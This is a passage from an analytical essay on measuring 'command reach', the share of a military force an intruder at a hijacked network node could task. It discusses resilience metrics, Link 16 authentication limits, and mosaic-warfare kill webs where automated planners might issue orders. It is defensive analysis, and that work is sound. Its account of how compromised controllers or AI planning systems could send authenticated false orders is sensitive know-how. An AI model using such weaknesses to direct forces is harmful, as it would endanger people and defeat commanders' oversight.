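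Privilege restriction gives each user or program only the rights its work requires. If P's work involves only three of the drones, D could reject P's orders to the other seven, and P's figure would fall to 7.5%. D could also reject any order from P that would send a drone over the force's own companies. That wouldn't change P's figure, but it would reduce what an intruder could do with the drones.

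Non-persistence means creating software or credentials when people need them and removing them afterwards. The force could erase P every hour and reinstall it from a clean copy with new credentials. P's reach would still be 25% for most of the day, but an intruder who could not break in again would lose the drones within an hour, provided the old credentials stopped working.

Diversity, which means using different products so that they don't all share one flaw, has a more mixed effect. In the earlier case of an intruder at P with a 60% chance of exploiting a flaw in each of C and F, running unrelated software on the two nodes cuts the chance of losing both from nearly 60% to 36%. But the chance of losing at least one rises from about 60% to 84%, because the intruder has two separate tries. That is probably a good trade for a commander who could survive losing one node but not both.

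### How MITRE scores a system

MITRE has worked on this since at least 2011, when its *Cyber Resiliency Engineering Framework* set out an initial list of goals and practices. Two MITRE engineers, Deborah Bodeau and Richard Graubart, also helped write the NIST guide. Their *Cyber Resilience Metrics* (2016) is for people who want to compare alternative designs or check whether a system is improving.

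Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues collected nearly 500 representative metrics in *Cyber Resiliency Metrics Catalog*. The entries are generic starting points that MITRE intends users to complete for their own systems.

MITRE developed a scoring method that Active Cyber's *Measuring the Cyber Resiliency of OT and IT Systems* describes as giving managers "a simple relative measure". The people responsible for a system rate how much each objective matters. Specialists then rate how well the system carries out the activities behind each objective, and the method combines the ratings into a single weighted score.

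Suppose the invented force rates designs on two of the guide's objectives, "continue" (keep the mission running), weighted 0.7, and "constrain", weighted 0.3. One design scores 90 for continuing and 30 for constraining, which gives 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. Another scores 75 and 65, which also gives 72, even though an intruder might be able to task far more units in the first design. A commander who wants to know about reach should therefore ask for the "constrain" score separately, though even that is a rating, not a number of units.

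In *Cyber Resiliency Metrics and Scoring in Practice*, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues at MITRE say that the results are sensitive to many assumptions about the mission, the architecture and the threat, and recommend worked examples to make these assumptions explicit. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for comparing two forces.

### The Army's truck experiments

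In *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, a 2023 paper from the Army Research Laboratory, Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove prefer to measure resilience by attacking a system while it performs a mission and recording how its performance changes. They accept that expert scoring can help engineers find improvements, but describe two such methods as "essentially qualitative assessments".

The usual measure of resiliency is average performance during the mission divided by normal performance. On a graph, this is the area under the performance curve during an attack divided by the area under the normal curve. If a force works at 100% for 18 hours of a day and at 60% for the other 6, its score is (18 × 1 + 6 × 0.6) ÷ 24 = 0.90.

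Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) built a test bed for measuring cyber resilience, described in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*. They connected a set of Toyota vehicle controllers to a military truck simulated in a video-game engine. An automated driver steered the truck over a virtual course of about 151 km with roads, hills and rough ground. Simulating the truck cost far less than attacking a real one hundreds of times would have.

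In one example, simulated malware infects the controller for the engine's cooling fan and stops it from switching the fan off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. Defensive software monitors the coolant temperature. When it detects an anomaly, it waits to confirm that the problem is real, then reinstalls the controller's software, which takes the controller offline for 20 seconds.

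They ran the attack twice, in runs of 800 seconds each:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Effect begins | 307 s | 669 s |
| Recovery begins | 408 s | 774 s |
| Fuel efficiency lost while the effect lasted | 10.76% | 11.42% |

Two runs of one simulated attack can't establish how resilient a truck is, and Ellis and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of the method. They planned to repeat the work with a real vehicle.

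Kott and colleagues supply the mathematics. They object that the usual measure lumps the attack and the defence together, so it reveals little about either. In their model, malware drags performance down while "bonware", meaning everything in the vehicle that resists or repairs the damage, pulls it back up:

rate of change of performance = B × (normal performance − current performance) − M × current performance

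M is the strength of the malware, and B is the strength of the bonware. If both stay constant, performance settles at B ÷ (M + B) of normal. If the bonware were three times as strong as the malware, for example, the truck would end up at 75% of normal. When Ellis and colleagues fitted the model to their first run, M was 0.008 before the recovery and B was 0.048 after it began, so the truck recovered much faster than it had declined.

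*Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (Weisman, Kott and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to repeat such experiments systematically, using a model of a truck with an autonomous cyber-defence system. The Army could use experiments like these to test whether a new defence improves a truck's cyber resilience, which it cannot do with a dependency map or an attack graph.

### Idle units and hijacked units

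If every unit in the invented force contributes equally, the missing 40% means that 16 of the 40 units stopped contributing for six hours. The score of 0.90 doesn't show whether those units were idle or taking orders from an intruder.

Kott and colleagues build this gap into their model by assuming that performance never falls below zero. A truck that breaks down and a truck that an intruder drives to the enemy both score zero, because neither delivers anything to its own side. Weisman and colleagues define cyber resilience as a system's ability to resist an attack and return to working order. That definition suits a truck making a delivery, but command reach is about systems that work for the attacker.

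Measuring unit-hours under false tasking would separate the two cases. These are the total hours that units spend acting on an intruder's orders. Dividing them by all the unit-hours in the period gives a share. The invented force has 40 × 24 = 960 unit-hours in a day, so ten drones that obey an intruder for six hours account for 60 of them, or 6.25%.

| What the 16 missing units were doing for 6 hours | Resilience score | Share of unit-hours under false tasking |
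|---|---|---|
| All idle | 0.90 | 0% |
| 6 batteries idle, 10 drones obeying an intruder | 0.90 | 6.25% |
| 6 aircraft and 10 drones obeying an intruder | 0.90 | 10% |

None of the published resiliency measures described here counts this, but the truck experiment shows that researchers could collect the data. In each 800-second run, malware kept the fully working cooling fan running for about 100 seconds. The hijack reduced fuel efficiency, but that loss doesn't show how long the hijack lasted.

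The measure can also detect an attack that leaves the resilience score unchanged. An intruder who wants to stay hidden might order the ten drones to do useful surveillance for six hours. Mission performance would stay at 100% and the resilience score at 1.00, but the drones would have spent 60 unit-hours under false tasking.

It also accounts for limits that command reach leaves out. Suppose D lets P direct any of the ten drones, but only three at once. P's direct command reach is still 25%, because any of the ten would accept its order. But in six hours an intruder could accumulate at most 18 unit-hours, or just under 2% of the day's total.

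The measure can understate the danger of a brief hijacking. Ten drones that obey an intruder for six minutes account for only one unit-hour, or about 0.1% of the day's total, but they could attack one of the force's own companies in that time. An analyst should therefore report the largest number of units hijacked at any moment as well as the total.

Counting false orders after an attack is also difficult. D might have sent real orders from the staff and false ones from the intruder in the same hour, and investigators would need good logs to tell them apart. When Chiulli reviewed the NGC2 prototype, it kept no logs of what its users did.

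### Checking that a limit holds

When the engineers split D in two, P's reach falls to 12.5% only if P can't use the second machine. P might be able to use it if an administrator set the same password on both machines, or if both run software with the same flaw. The limit is therefore a claim about command reach, namely that whoever controls P can task at most five drones. Someone has to check that claim, probably with a privilege graph for the password and an attack graph for the flaw. Assuming a compromise makes an exact forecast less important, but an estimate is still necessary.

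Resiliency engineers can fairly answer that a maximum is easier to check than an exact figure, especially when the units enforce the maximum themselves. If each drone accepts orders from only one of the two machines and verifies the sender, a technician can check the maximum by inspecting ten drones instead of tracing every route through the network. Ellis and colleagues describe similar protection for trucks. A message an attacker injects anywhere on a truck's internal network reaches every controller on it, so engineers can put a filter in front of the important controllers or inside them.

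This check covers each machine separately. An intruder who takes over both machines could still task all ten drones, so the commander also needs to know how likely one break-in is to lead to the other.

There is little evidence that limits work in practice. For example, Heat-ray's large reductions in reach were calculated, not tested against attackers. A red team can show that a limit fails by getting past it, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the limit holds, because the team may only have run out of time. Limits on the authority that an AI agent can pass to other agents also need to be tested against attackers.

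A limit that holds on a normal day may also fail during an attack, because of measures meant to keep the mission going. If one of D's two machines breaks down, the force will want the other to take over its five drones. An intruder who controls P could crash the machine P can't use and wait for its drones to switch to the one P can use. P's direct command reach would go back to 25%, even though each machine had worked as designed. To prevent this, the force could require an officer to approve the switch on a separate device, but no one would direct the five drones until the officer responded.

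## Whether network access gives authority to command

A limit on P's reach holds only if the units beyond it refuse P's orders. With privilege graphs and control structures, analysts also had to ask each unit which orders it accepts. If being able to send a unit data meant being able to command it, analysts could skip those interviews. The share of the force P could task would then equal its network reachability, 75%, instead of 25%.

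Anyone with access to the NGC2 prototype could open every application, but Parisel holds that one AI agent's influence over another doesn't imply command authority.

US military rules support the second position. They define command and control as authority that a "properly designated commander" exercises over assigned forces, so an intruder never has any. But a unit may obey an intruder anyway if it can't tell the intruder from its commander. Command reach therefore depends on what units check before they act, and an analyst has to know both the rules and how well people and machines enforce them.

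### Four kinds of authority

US joint doctrine has four main kinds of authority over operations. The broadest is combatant command, held by the officers who run the large commands, such as Central Command. These officers cannot delegate it, but they can delegate operational control and tactical control to the commanders below them, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. *Joint Staff Organization*, an Army course text, describes tactical control as detailed and usually local direction of movements. The fourth kind, support, lets one commander call on another's help without taking over their units.

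| Authority | What the holder may do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant command | assign tasks, set objectives, organise forces, direct logistics and joint training | little, within the assigned forces |
| Operational control | organise and employ forces, assign tasks, set objectives | normally logistics, administration, discipline and unit training |
| Tactical control | direct movements and manoeuvres for an assigned mission | reorganising the units, administration, logistics |
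| Support | say what help is needed, where and when | normally the choice of units and methods, which stays with the supporting commander |

The military service that owns a unit may not command it in an operation. For example, US Naval Forces Central Command consists of Navy forces but is subordinate to the commander of Central Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An analyst therefore can't infer who may order a ship to sail from which service runs its computers.

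Administrative control covers matters such as personnel and supply. An officer who runs L might have this authority over the aircraft units but no right to send an aircraft anywhere.

Suppose in the invented force, D's commander supports F's. F's commander may ask for a certain hill to be watched at noon, and D's commander chooses which drones to send. If F's staff also had a login on D, they could send a particular drone themselves. They would be exceeding their authority, but the drone would still go because it checks only the login, not the support relationship.

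Authority to command doesn't give network access either. The general in charge of all 40 units has authority over every drone, but if the general's account has no rights on D, an intruder who steals that account can't task any drones through D.

People can enforce these rules only if they know them. Joint Staff J7, which trains joint headquarters, advises commanders to set up clear command relationships that don't depend solely on personal relationships, partly because units rotate in and out. A newly arrived soldier who doesn't know which headquarters may task her battery has no good reason to refuse an order from the wrong one.

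### Six conditions for an order to work

Before a unit acts on an order, six things have to be true:

1. The order arrives.
2. The receiver accepts the sender as genuine.
3. The sender holds a role that may give this order to this unit.
4. The message has a valid format.
5. The content is plausible. For example, a drone might reject a route that needs more fuel than it carries.
6. A person or a machine consents.

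For direct command reach, a machine must be able to give that consent on its own. The table applies the conditions to P, assuming C, F and D recognise P as a genuine part of the network.

| Condition | Units left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 40 | the whole force |
| arrives | 30 | the 10 companies obey only voice orders |
| sender is genuine | 30 | C, F and D recognise P |
| right role | 10 | P may issue orders only on D |
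| valid format | 10 | P uses D's own software to send them |
| plausible content | 10 | each drone would accept an ordinary change of route |
| machine consents | 10 | D's drones have no human check |

The count can stay the same or fall at each row, but it can never rise, because a unit that fails one condition can't rejoin the list by meeting a later one. To put this more formally, let Sᵢ(o) be the set of units for which order o meets condition i. The units that would act on o are those in all six sets:

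S₁(o) ∩ S₂(o) ∩ S₃(o) ∩ S₄(o) ∩ S₅(o) ∩ S₆(o)

This overlap can't be larger than S₁(o), the units the order reaches. Since that is true of every order P could send, P's direct command reach can't exceed 75%, the share of the force its messages can reach, including messages that other nodes pass on.

An analyst who knows nothing about one of the conditions can leave it out, and the result will still be a ceiling, though a higher one. This is the best argument for reporting network reachability when time is short. For P, though, also checking roles removes 20 of the 30 units. For C, consent matters more. C has the right role for all 12 aircraft, but if the officer approves orders on a separate device and the aircraft verify that approval, C's direct command reach is zero.

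A single order has to meet all six conditions. Suppose the drones accept route changes from P but release weapons only on orders from an officer's account. P's order to change route meets all six conditions. P's order to fire might be correctly formatted, but it fails the role condition. An analyst who ticked "role" because of the first order and "format" because of the second would wrongly conclude that P could make the drones fire.

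### Two ways past the ceiling

The ceiling applies to an intruder who stays at P with P's rights. If the intruder takes over C, C's rights and connections count as well, and C may be connected to units that P can't contact. The analyst then has to redo the whole calculation from the new position. Attack graphs and privilege graphs show which such moves are possible, so they are needed even when role rules are strict.

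An intruder can also task units indirectly, by deceiving staff. P can't send anything to the 10 infantry companies, but it could falsely report to the staff that enemy troops are approaching a bridge. If an officer believes the report and radios all 10 companies to go there, the order meets every condition, because a real officer with the right role gave it. P's indirect command reach could therefore include units outside its network reachability, and in the worst case all 40 units. How often staff would believe P is a separate dispute.

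### How Link 16 divides up the airwaves

Link 16 is a good test of the difference between sending a message and giving an order, because it puts many units on one radio network and also carries orders. It is a tactical data link, a radio system that lets military computers exchange messages in fixed formats. Stevens's *Single Integrated Air Picture* describes it as the main network the US services use to build a shared picture of everything in the air. NATO and other allied forces also use it. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice and Data Link Networking* (2014) projected that nearly 5,000 aircraft, ships and other platforms would have it by 2015.

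The units take turns to transmit. Each second contains 128 time slots, which planners assign in advance. Some slots belong to a single unit, while several units share others and choose among them at random. The radios also jump between 51 frequencies in a pattern that looks random, which makes them hard to jam.

Link 16 has no control station, unlike the older Link 11, which stopped working without one. One unit supplies the clock, but an established network can run for hours if that unit drops out. Losing any single radio therefore has little effect on the network, but a commander can't infer from this what orders someone could send from that radio.

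Planners also divide the slots into participation groups, each for one function, such as surveillance, electronic warfare, air control or voice. Units join only the groups they need. A fighter outside a group doesn't receive that group's messages, so which units a node can reach on Link 16 depends on the type of message. A ship might be able to send a fighter its radar data but have no channel for sending a mission.

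### Who may assign a mission

Some Link 16 units can direct others, while the rest can't or can do so only to a limited extent. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), an official guide for all four US services, makes this distinction using an older American name for Link 16. Radar aircraft and command ships are in the first group, and fighters are mostly in the second.

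A controller uses a mission assignment message to give a fighter a mission or a target. The crew answers that they will comply or that they cannot. Other messages give the fighter a course to fly or hand it over to a new controller. A handover is complete only when the new controller acknowledges taking charge, so it should always be clear who controls the aircraft.

Northrop Grumman notes that units without a command role can optionally send mission assignments too, so an analyst who assumed that no fighter could ever task another would get some counts wrong.

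An example in the official guide, with four air-control groups, shows how far the different limits can reduce the count. The F-14D is now retired, but the arithmetic would work the same way for newer aircraft.

| Controller | Fighters it controls | Message key |
|---|---|---|
| aircraft carrier | 8 F-14Ds | 1 |
| E-2C radar aircraft | 8 F-14Ds | 1 |
| another E-2C | 4 F-14Ds | 1 |
| E-3A radar aircraft | 8 F-15s | 2 |

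Of the 28 fighters, 20 (71%) could read an assignment the first E-2C sent under key 1. The F-15s couldn't, because their air-control net uses a different message key. The E-2C controls only 8 of those 20, or 29% of all 28. If every pilot has to agree before acting, the E-2C's direct command reach is zero.

The 29% figure needs checking. The four groups use separate frequency patterns to avoid interfering with one another, but this does not establish that an aircraft checks whether a sender has authority to command it. An analyst should confirm that each aircraft can identify its controller and rejects assignments from anyone else.

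The zero could mislead a commander more seriously, because a report that gave only the direct figure would make a hijacked controller look harmless. The eight pilots fall under the E-2C's indirect command reach by definition, since a person has to agree to the order. But a pilot who receives a mission from her assigned controller, unlike an officer weighing a suggestion from P, is supposed to carry it out unless she has a reason not to. The E-2C's indirect reach is therefore probably close to all eight fighters, at least for orders that look normal.

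### What the keys prove

Link 16 encrypts each message with one key and uses another to scramble the radio signal, including its pattern of frequencies. A unit needs the signal key to receive a transmission and the message key to read it. These keys make it much harder for outsiders to listen or join in.

A receiver can tell from the encryption that a message came from a terminal that holds the keys, but not whether the terminal's owner still controls it or whether the message is true. If an intruder controlled the E-2C's mission computer, the aircraft's radio would still encrypt messages correctly. A badly adjusted radar can also put an airliner ten miles from its real position, and that report will be encrypted correctly too.

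A hijacked node can send a false order even if the encryption has no flaw, and that order could meet all of the computer industry's standards for information security. The National Academies' *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999) lists these as confidentiality, authentication (confirming who sent a message), data integrity (confirming that nobody changed it on the way), non-repudiation (preventing senders from later denying what they sent) and resistance to attacks that block service.

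Keys can help again once somebody has identified a compromised unit. Link 16 has messages for distributing new keys by radio, so the force could change the keys on every terminal except that one. The harm the unit does before then depends on how quickly people notice the compromise, and the keys don't affect that.

A message's origin can be lost when it crosses from one network to another. In 2000, some ships passed data between Link 16 and older links, translating each message on the way. Operators on ships with the older combat software couldn't tell which link a message had originally come from. A receiver can then authenticate the ship that forwarded the message but not its original source. An army that connects many older systems through a common data layer could have the same problem unless each message includes a record of its origin.

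Newer radios won't necessarily change this. By 2014, a second generation of Link 16 terminals was replacing the first. The new terminals were smaller and cheaper but still had to work with the old secure signal. To make every receiver check more than the keys, the services would presumably have to update thousands of platforms in many countries.

### Track reports and who can contradict them

Link 16 carries mostly information. Units with radar send track reports, which give an object's position and whether it is friendly or hostile. A fighter that can't assign missions may still send reports that influence what many other crews do. If a battery's crew fired at an aircraft because of a false report, the fighter that sent it would have caused the shot without having any authority over the battery.

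Each report carries a quality score from 0 to 15, and the top score means the position is accurate to within 50 feet. The score covers only position, so a report with the top score can still identify a friendly aircraft as hostile.

One unit is normally responsible for reporting each track, because otherwise three ships watching the same aircraft might make it look like three aircraft. But everyone else may then be relying on one unit's view of the object. Link 16 does have messages that let other units report a conflict over what a track is and merge duplicates. Friendly units also regularly broadcast their own position and identity, which makes them harder to mistake for enemies.

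These checks work best when a second unit can detect the same object. If only the E-2C's radar reaches that far, nobody has anything to compare its report with.

The F-14D shows how weak a pilot's check on orders could be. It couldn't process the tracks that other units shared on the surveillance group, and it received its track data from the E-2C over the air-control group. Its software also couldn't run air control and the fighter-to-fighter group at the same time, so a crew under control got both their orders and most of their wider picture from the same aircraft. If the E-2C had sent a false target and an order to attack it, the track data would have matched the order. The crew might still have caught the mistake with their own radar, their eyes or the voice radio.

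The sixth condition is therefore worth much less when the person who consents depends on the sender for information. The same applies to the officers at C and F. If P drafts the flight plan and also supplies the map the officer uses to check it, her approval shows little more than that the plan matches P's data. Giving her a second source, such as reports directly from the aircraft, would help more than adding a second approval based on the same map.

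Training also affects these checks. A 2020 U.S. Air Force manual sets knowledge and performance standards for people who use data links. An analyst can learn from standards and message formats what crews are able to check, but not what they will notice under pressure. To find that out, testers would have to let a genuine controller send bad assignments during an exercise and count how many crews accept them. The services probably wouldn't publish the results.

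### Weapons with no crew to refuse

Link 16's message list has grown since 2000. At that time, participation group 18 was for coordinating weapons through exchanges between units. By 2014, Northrop Grumman listed it as the group for network-enabled weapons, which can take instructions after launch. The newer list also has messages, absent from the 2000 list, that give a weapon directives, return its compliance response and transfer control of it to someone else.

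Interest in using the link this way continues. MITRE's *Link 16 Interoperability* (2024) describes guidebooks based on nearly three decades of Air Force experience, including volumes on digital command and control and on coordinating weapons.

A weapon in flight has no crew, so its compliance response comes from software. Suppose the eight fighters under the first E-2C have each launched two weapons that accept new targets from the E-2C. If the analyst counts each weapon in flight as a unit, the force now has 44 units, of which 28 are fighters and 16 are weapons. An intruder who controls the E-2C could redirect the 16 weapons without anyone's agreement, so the E-2C's direct command reach rises from zero to 36% until the weapons land.

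The first four conditions would not help, because the order would arrive from a genuine controller with the right role and in the right format. The remaining condition is plausibility, and engineers could build a check for it into each weapon before launch. If each weapon stored the boundary of the area it may strike and rejected any target outside it, an intruder could still redirect all 16, but only within that area. Like the drones' firing zones, the boundary would have to come from a source other than the controller, and the weapon would have to ignore any attempt to change it in flight.

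## Whether estimates hold when kill webs keep changing

Link 16 planners decide in advance which units join which groups, so an analyst can mostly look up who may direct whom. Some strategists want future forces to rearrange those relationships during a mission, whenever the enemy destroys a ship or jams a radio link. An accurate count of the units P could task might then be wrong an hour later.

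### The case for recombining forces

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A destroyer can complete every step with its own radar, command centre and missiles. In *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), Clark, Patt and Schramm argue that the US military relies too heavily on such units. They are few and expensive, and they can combine in only a few ways, so an enemy can predict what they will do. The three wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, with sponsorship from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

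DARPA calls the alternative mosaic warfare. The military would replace a small fraction of its large units with many smaller ones that each do one or two jobs. For example, a frigate and several unmanned boats could take the place of three destroyers. Commanders would treat this pool of sensors, command nodes and weapons as a kill web. They would choose combinations before an operation, as in a basic kill web, but could also change them during it, so a drone that starts as a sensor might become a decoy or a radio relay.

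According to War on the Rocks, the US Marine Corps already assembles forces for particular missions, and mosaic warfare adds speed and complexity. In JAPCC's *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, Patt calls the older approach "very brittle" because linking one system to another took years of engineering. Maps of these links presumably stayed accurate because new ones took so long to build.

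The proposal would also change who commands whom. Clark and colleagues think the Pentagon's networks have failed partly because planners fixed the chain of command first and then tried to build communications to support it everywhere. They would instead let each commander control the units he or she can still contact. Software would divide a large force into cells, each under its own commander, and redraw the cells as communications changed.

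This weakens the distinction between P's 75% network reachability and its 25% direct command reach, because whether a node could task a unit would depend partly on whether the two were in contact. The figures still wouldn't be equal, because the commander chooses which of the units in contact the software may use, and the software keeps their number manageable.

### A marketplace for units

Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) is a DARPA programme for assembling kill webs across the services. According to DARPA's *ACK*, a commander today has little idea what the other services could offer during an operation, and each service has its own missions to weigh against a request for help. ACK adapts methods from online shopping. Commanders ask for an effect, units that could supply it make offers, and software helps the commanders compare them. C4ISRNet's *A weapon system ‘raises its hand’ if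 available under DARPA program* reports that Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible, said the aim was to find a "good enough" capability.

DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an early Air Force demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. The demonstration also used STITCHES, a DARPA tool that translates between systems with different data formats. A year later, BAE Systems won a $6.5 million contract for the programme's second phase, after demonstrating software that updated a plan (I-Connect007's *DARPA Selected BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning*, 2021).

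Clark and colleagues describe a similar control system, in which the commander sets the tasks, units bid on them, and the software proposes plans. At first, human staff would send out the orders for the chosen plan, but later the system might send them itself. An intruder who controlled the system at that stage might be able to task every unit that would act on its orders without further human approval.

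### What the wargames tested

Clark and colleagues ran three wargames set in about 2035. One team commanded a traditional force and planned much as US staffs do today. The other commanded a mosaic force of roughly equal overall strength and used a simple version of the control system, which offered three plans each turn. Players who disliked all three could not write their own, so they had to change their instructions and run the software again.

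The researchers measured complexity by counting the different kill chains each group of units could form. In the third game, about three-quarters of the mosaic groups scored higher than about three-quarters of the traditional ones. The mosaic teams also planned faster, and only they achieved their objective of overwhelming an enemy missile and radar network in East Africa. They lost more units, but their lost equipment cost less than a third as much as the traditional team's.

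These results are weak evidence about a real war, and Clark and colleagues give most of the reasons themselves. The enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't show whether complexity confused anyone. The mosaic side had more planners. The games also assumed that engineers had solved problems of supply, communications, autonomy and AI control. The players tended to accept the software's proposals without much question, which matters more if an intruder could write the proposals. The enemy jammed communications, but the account of the games includes no case of it taking over the control system.

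### How far the US military had got by 2026

The Pentagon's wider effort to connect its forces is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). In February 2024, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the Pentagon had achieved a "minimum viable" version of it (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*).

Fourteen months later, GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that the department still had no framework to guide its spending on the effort or track progress. The services were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. The original slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely saw this as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO made three recommendations, all still listed as open on its online tracker in July 2026.

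Parts of the idea have advanced further. GAO describes experiments, held about every three months, that use live data on working networks and include joint kill webs as one of three themes. Central Command said methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. In July 2026, ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* listed "advanced killwebs" among the Marine Corps' current efforts. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, according to MeriTalk.

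No force yet seems able to rearrange itself across all the services during a battle, which is the case that most worries analysts who map kill webs. But slower changes are already a problem. GAO reports that one Army corps developed 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment, or about one every five days. Any of them could have changed what one system could do on another, so a map revised once a year could have become outdated dozens of times between revisions.

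### 100,000 chains but only 400 links

Suppose a kill chain has five functions: finding a target, tracking it, deciding to strike, relaying the order and striking. If ten nodes can perform each function, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible chains, too many for any team to interview people about each one. A sixth function that ten nodes can perform would raise the number to a million.

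Measuring command reach doesn't require listing every chain. A node that makes the decision to strike appears in 10,000 of the chains, but all 10,000 end in the same ten weapons. To find out which weapons it could task, an analyst only needs to know which nodes can pass something to which others. There are 100 possible links between each function and the next, and four such steps, so 400 links cover all 100,000 chains. Attack graph tools became practical through a similar shortcut.

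The shortcut fails if one link depends on another. For example, a weapon might accept an order from a certain command node only when a particular radar has tracked the target. The analyst then has to record the combination of links, and many such rules could bring back much of the original difficulty.

Keeping the 400 links up to date is a separate problem. In *Mission assurance proof-of-concept*, Buchanan, Larkin and D'Amico (2012) found that manual maps of which missions depend on which machines "rapidly become outdated" because both networks and missions change. Even RAND's streamlined method allows a team a few months for one mission.

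A map could go out of date quickly. Suppose each of the 30 networked units in the invented force has a 5% chance every hour of moving to a different node, and none moves back. After one hour, the chance that all 30 entries are still correct is 0.95^30, or about 21%. After a day, about nine entries would still be correct.

The number of units a node directs can stay the same even when the map of which node directs which unit is out of date. If D gives a drone to F and receives an aircraft from C, two entries in the map are wrong, but D still directs ten units. A commander can therefore rely more on an estimate of how many units P could task than on a list of which ones.

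### Updating the map automatically

One way to keep up with a changing kill web is to rebuild the map continuously. Buchanan and colleagues' tool, Camus, fills in its map of machines, missions and users from data already on the network. A mosaic force might suit this approach well, because its control system can't assign units without recording who has them, and the map could be a copy of that record.

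The copy would be only as trustworthy as the control system, though. An intruder who took over that system could hide a loan of aircraft from the people watching the map, so the units should report separately whose orders they accept. Some networks may also have no central record to copy. For example, the software the Marine Corps is evaluating lets devices connect directly over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or radio without a central server.

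Another reply is to give every link a start time and an end time, which makes the map a time-dependent graph. Suppose that D borrows four aircraft from 9 to 10 a.m., and that an administrator first gives P credentials on D at noon. The time-dependent graph would show no route from P through D to the aircraft, because D returned them before P could use D. A map that merged the whole day's links would wrongly show one.

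The reverse sequence is harder to assess. If P loses its credentials at noon and D borrows the aircraft at 2 p.m., P can still task the aircraft if it left a scheduled order waiting on D. The analyst has to know whether D stores orders and whether it rechecks the sender's rights before sending a stored order.

Both methods are useful for investigating an intrusion or deciding what to disconnect now. They are less useful for planning, because nobody knows in advance which links a battle will create.

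### Counting every permitted arrangement

For planning, an analyst can use the rules that limit recombination instead of predicting what will happen. Suppose that D may borrow any 4 of C's 12 aircraft for an hour at a time, and that borrowed aircraft accept D's orders without a human check, as its drones do. There are 495 ways to choose four aircraft from 12, but the analyst doesn't have to examine each one. The rule supports two different figures:

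- **Peak reach** is the largest share of the force that P could task at any one moment. With ten drones and four borrowed aircraft, that is 14 units of 40, or 35%.
- **Reach over time** is the share that P could task at some moment or other. Any of the 12 aircraft might be on loan eventually, so that is 22 units, or 55%.

All 12 aircraft would take at least three hours to pass through D. Over those three hours, an intruder could accumulate at most 3 × 14 = 42 unit-hours of false tasking, not 3 × 22 = 66.

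The figures suit different decisions:

| Decision | Figure to use | P's result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to disconnect P now | reach in the current arrangement | 10 to 14 units |
| How large a reserve to keep out of P's control | peak reach | 14 units, which leaves 26 |
| Which units need their own checks on D's orders | reach over time | 22 units |
| Which units to inspect after an intrusion | units D actually directed while the intruder had access | 10 to 22 units |

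A commander who planned the reserve around 22 would hold back more protection than necessary. Using 14 to decide which aircraft need safeguards would be worse, because the four on loan could be any of them.

The peak stays at 14 only if aircraft stop following D's orders when they return to C and something outside D enforces the limit of four. If returned aircraft kept following D's orders, an intruder could hold 14 units in the first hour, 18 in the second and 22 in the third. If D's own software counted the loans, an intruder with full control of D could ignore the count and borrow all 12 aircraft at once, unless C refused to release them.

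Rules can interact. Suppose D may also borrow any three of F's eight batteries, but only when it has no aircraft on loan. Adding both loans to the drones gives 17 units, which is a safe upper bound but too high, because D can never have both loans at once. The true peak is still 14. Reach over time rises to all 30 networked units.

This method becomes less informative as the rules get looser. If any node could borrow any networked unit without limit, both of P's figures would be 75%, the same as its network reachability. Clark and colleagues propose keeping each commander's share of the force manageable so that the commander isn't overwhelmed. A firm limit of 15 units per node would also keep P's peak reach to 37.5%, provided that P had a route to only one node at a time.

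### Dropping a suspect node

Supporters of kill webs also argue that recombination limits damage. DARPA expects ACK to allow "rapid substitutions if a capability is lost", and Patt says that mosaic warfare makes the kill chain more resilient. If staff suspected that node D was compromised, they could move its drones to another node and continue the mission. In a fixed force, they might have to choose between grounding the drones and leaving them under an intruder's control.

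This advantage starts only when somebody notices the intrusion. A hijacked node may appear to work normally, unlike a destroyed one, which usually stops responding. The wargames showed that a mosaic force could absorb the loss of many cheap units, but they didn't test how quickly anyone would recognise a hijacked one.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that a fixed force needs an hour to move D's units to another node once staff suspect D, while a recombining force needs five minutes. In the recombining force, D always has four aircraft on loan. If detection takes T hours and the intruder uses every available unit throughout, the unit-hours under false tasking are:

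- fixed force: 10 × (T + 1)
- recombining force: 14 × (T + 1/12)

The two forces lose the same number of unit-hours when the detection time T is about 2.2 hours. If staff detect the intruder in 30 minutes, the recombining force loses about 8 unit-hours and the fixed force loses 15. If detection takes six hours, the recombining force's flexibility becomes a disadvantage, and it loses about 85 unit-hours while the fixed force loses 70.

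The replacement also can't share D's flaws. A marketplace adds another difficulty. In Clark and colleagues' design, units report their own position and condition when they bid, so a hijacked node could misreport both to win more work. The software would need to check bids against information from other sources.

A commander can also allow substitution without allowing loans. Suppose F may take over D's drones after an officer approves the switch, but D may never borrow aircraft. The force can still drop D quickly, and P's peak reach through D stays at 10 units. The drawback is that D can't use C's aircraft even when there is a good reason to.

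## Whether people who follow AI recommendations count as reach

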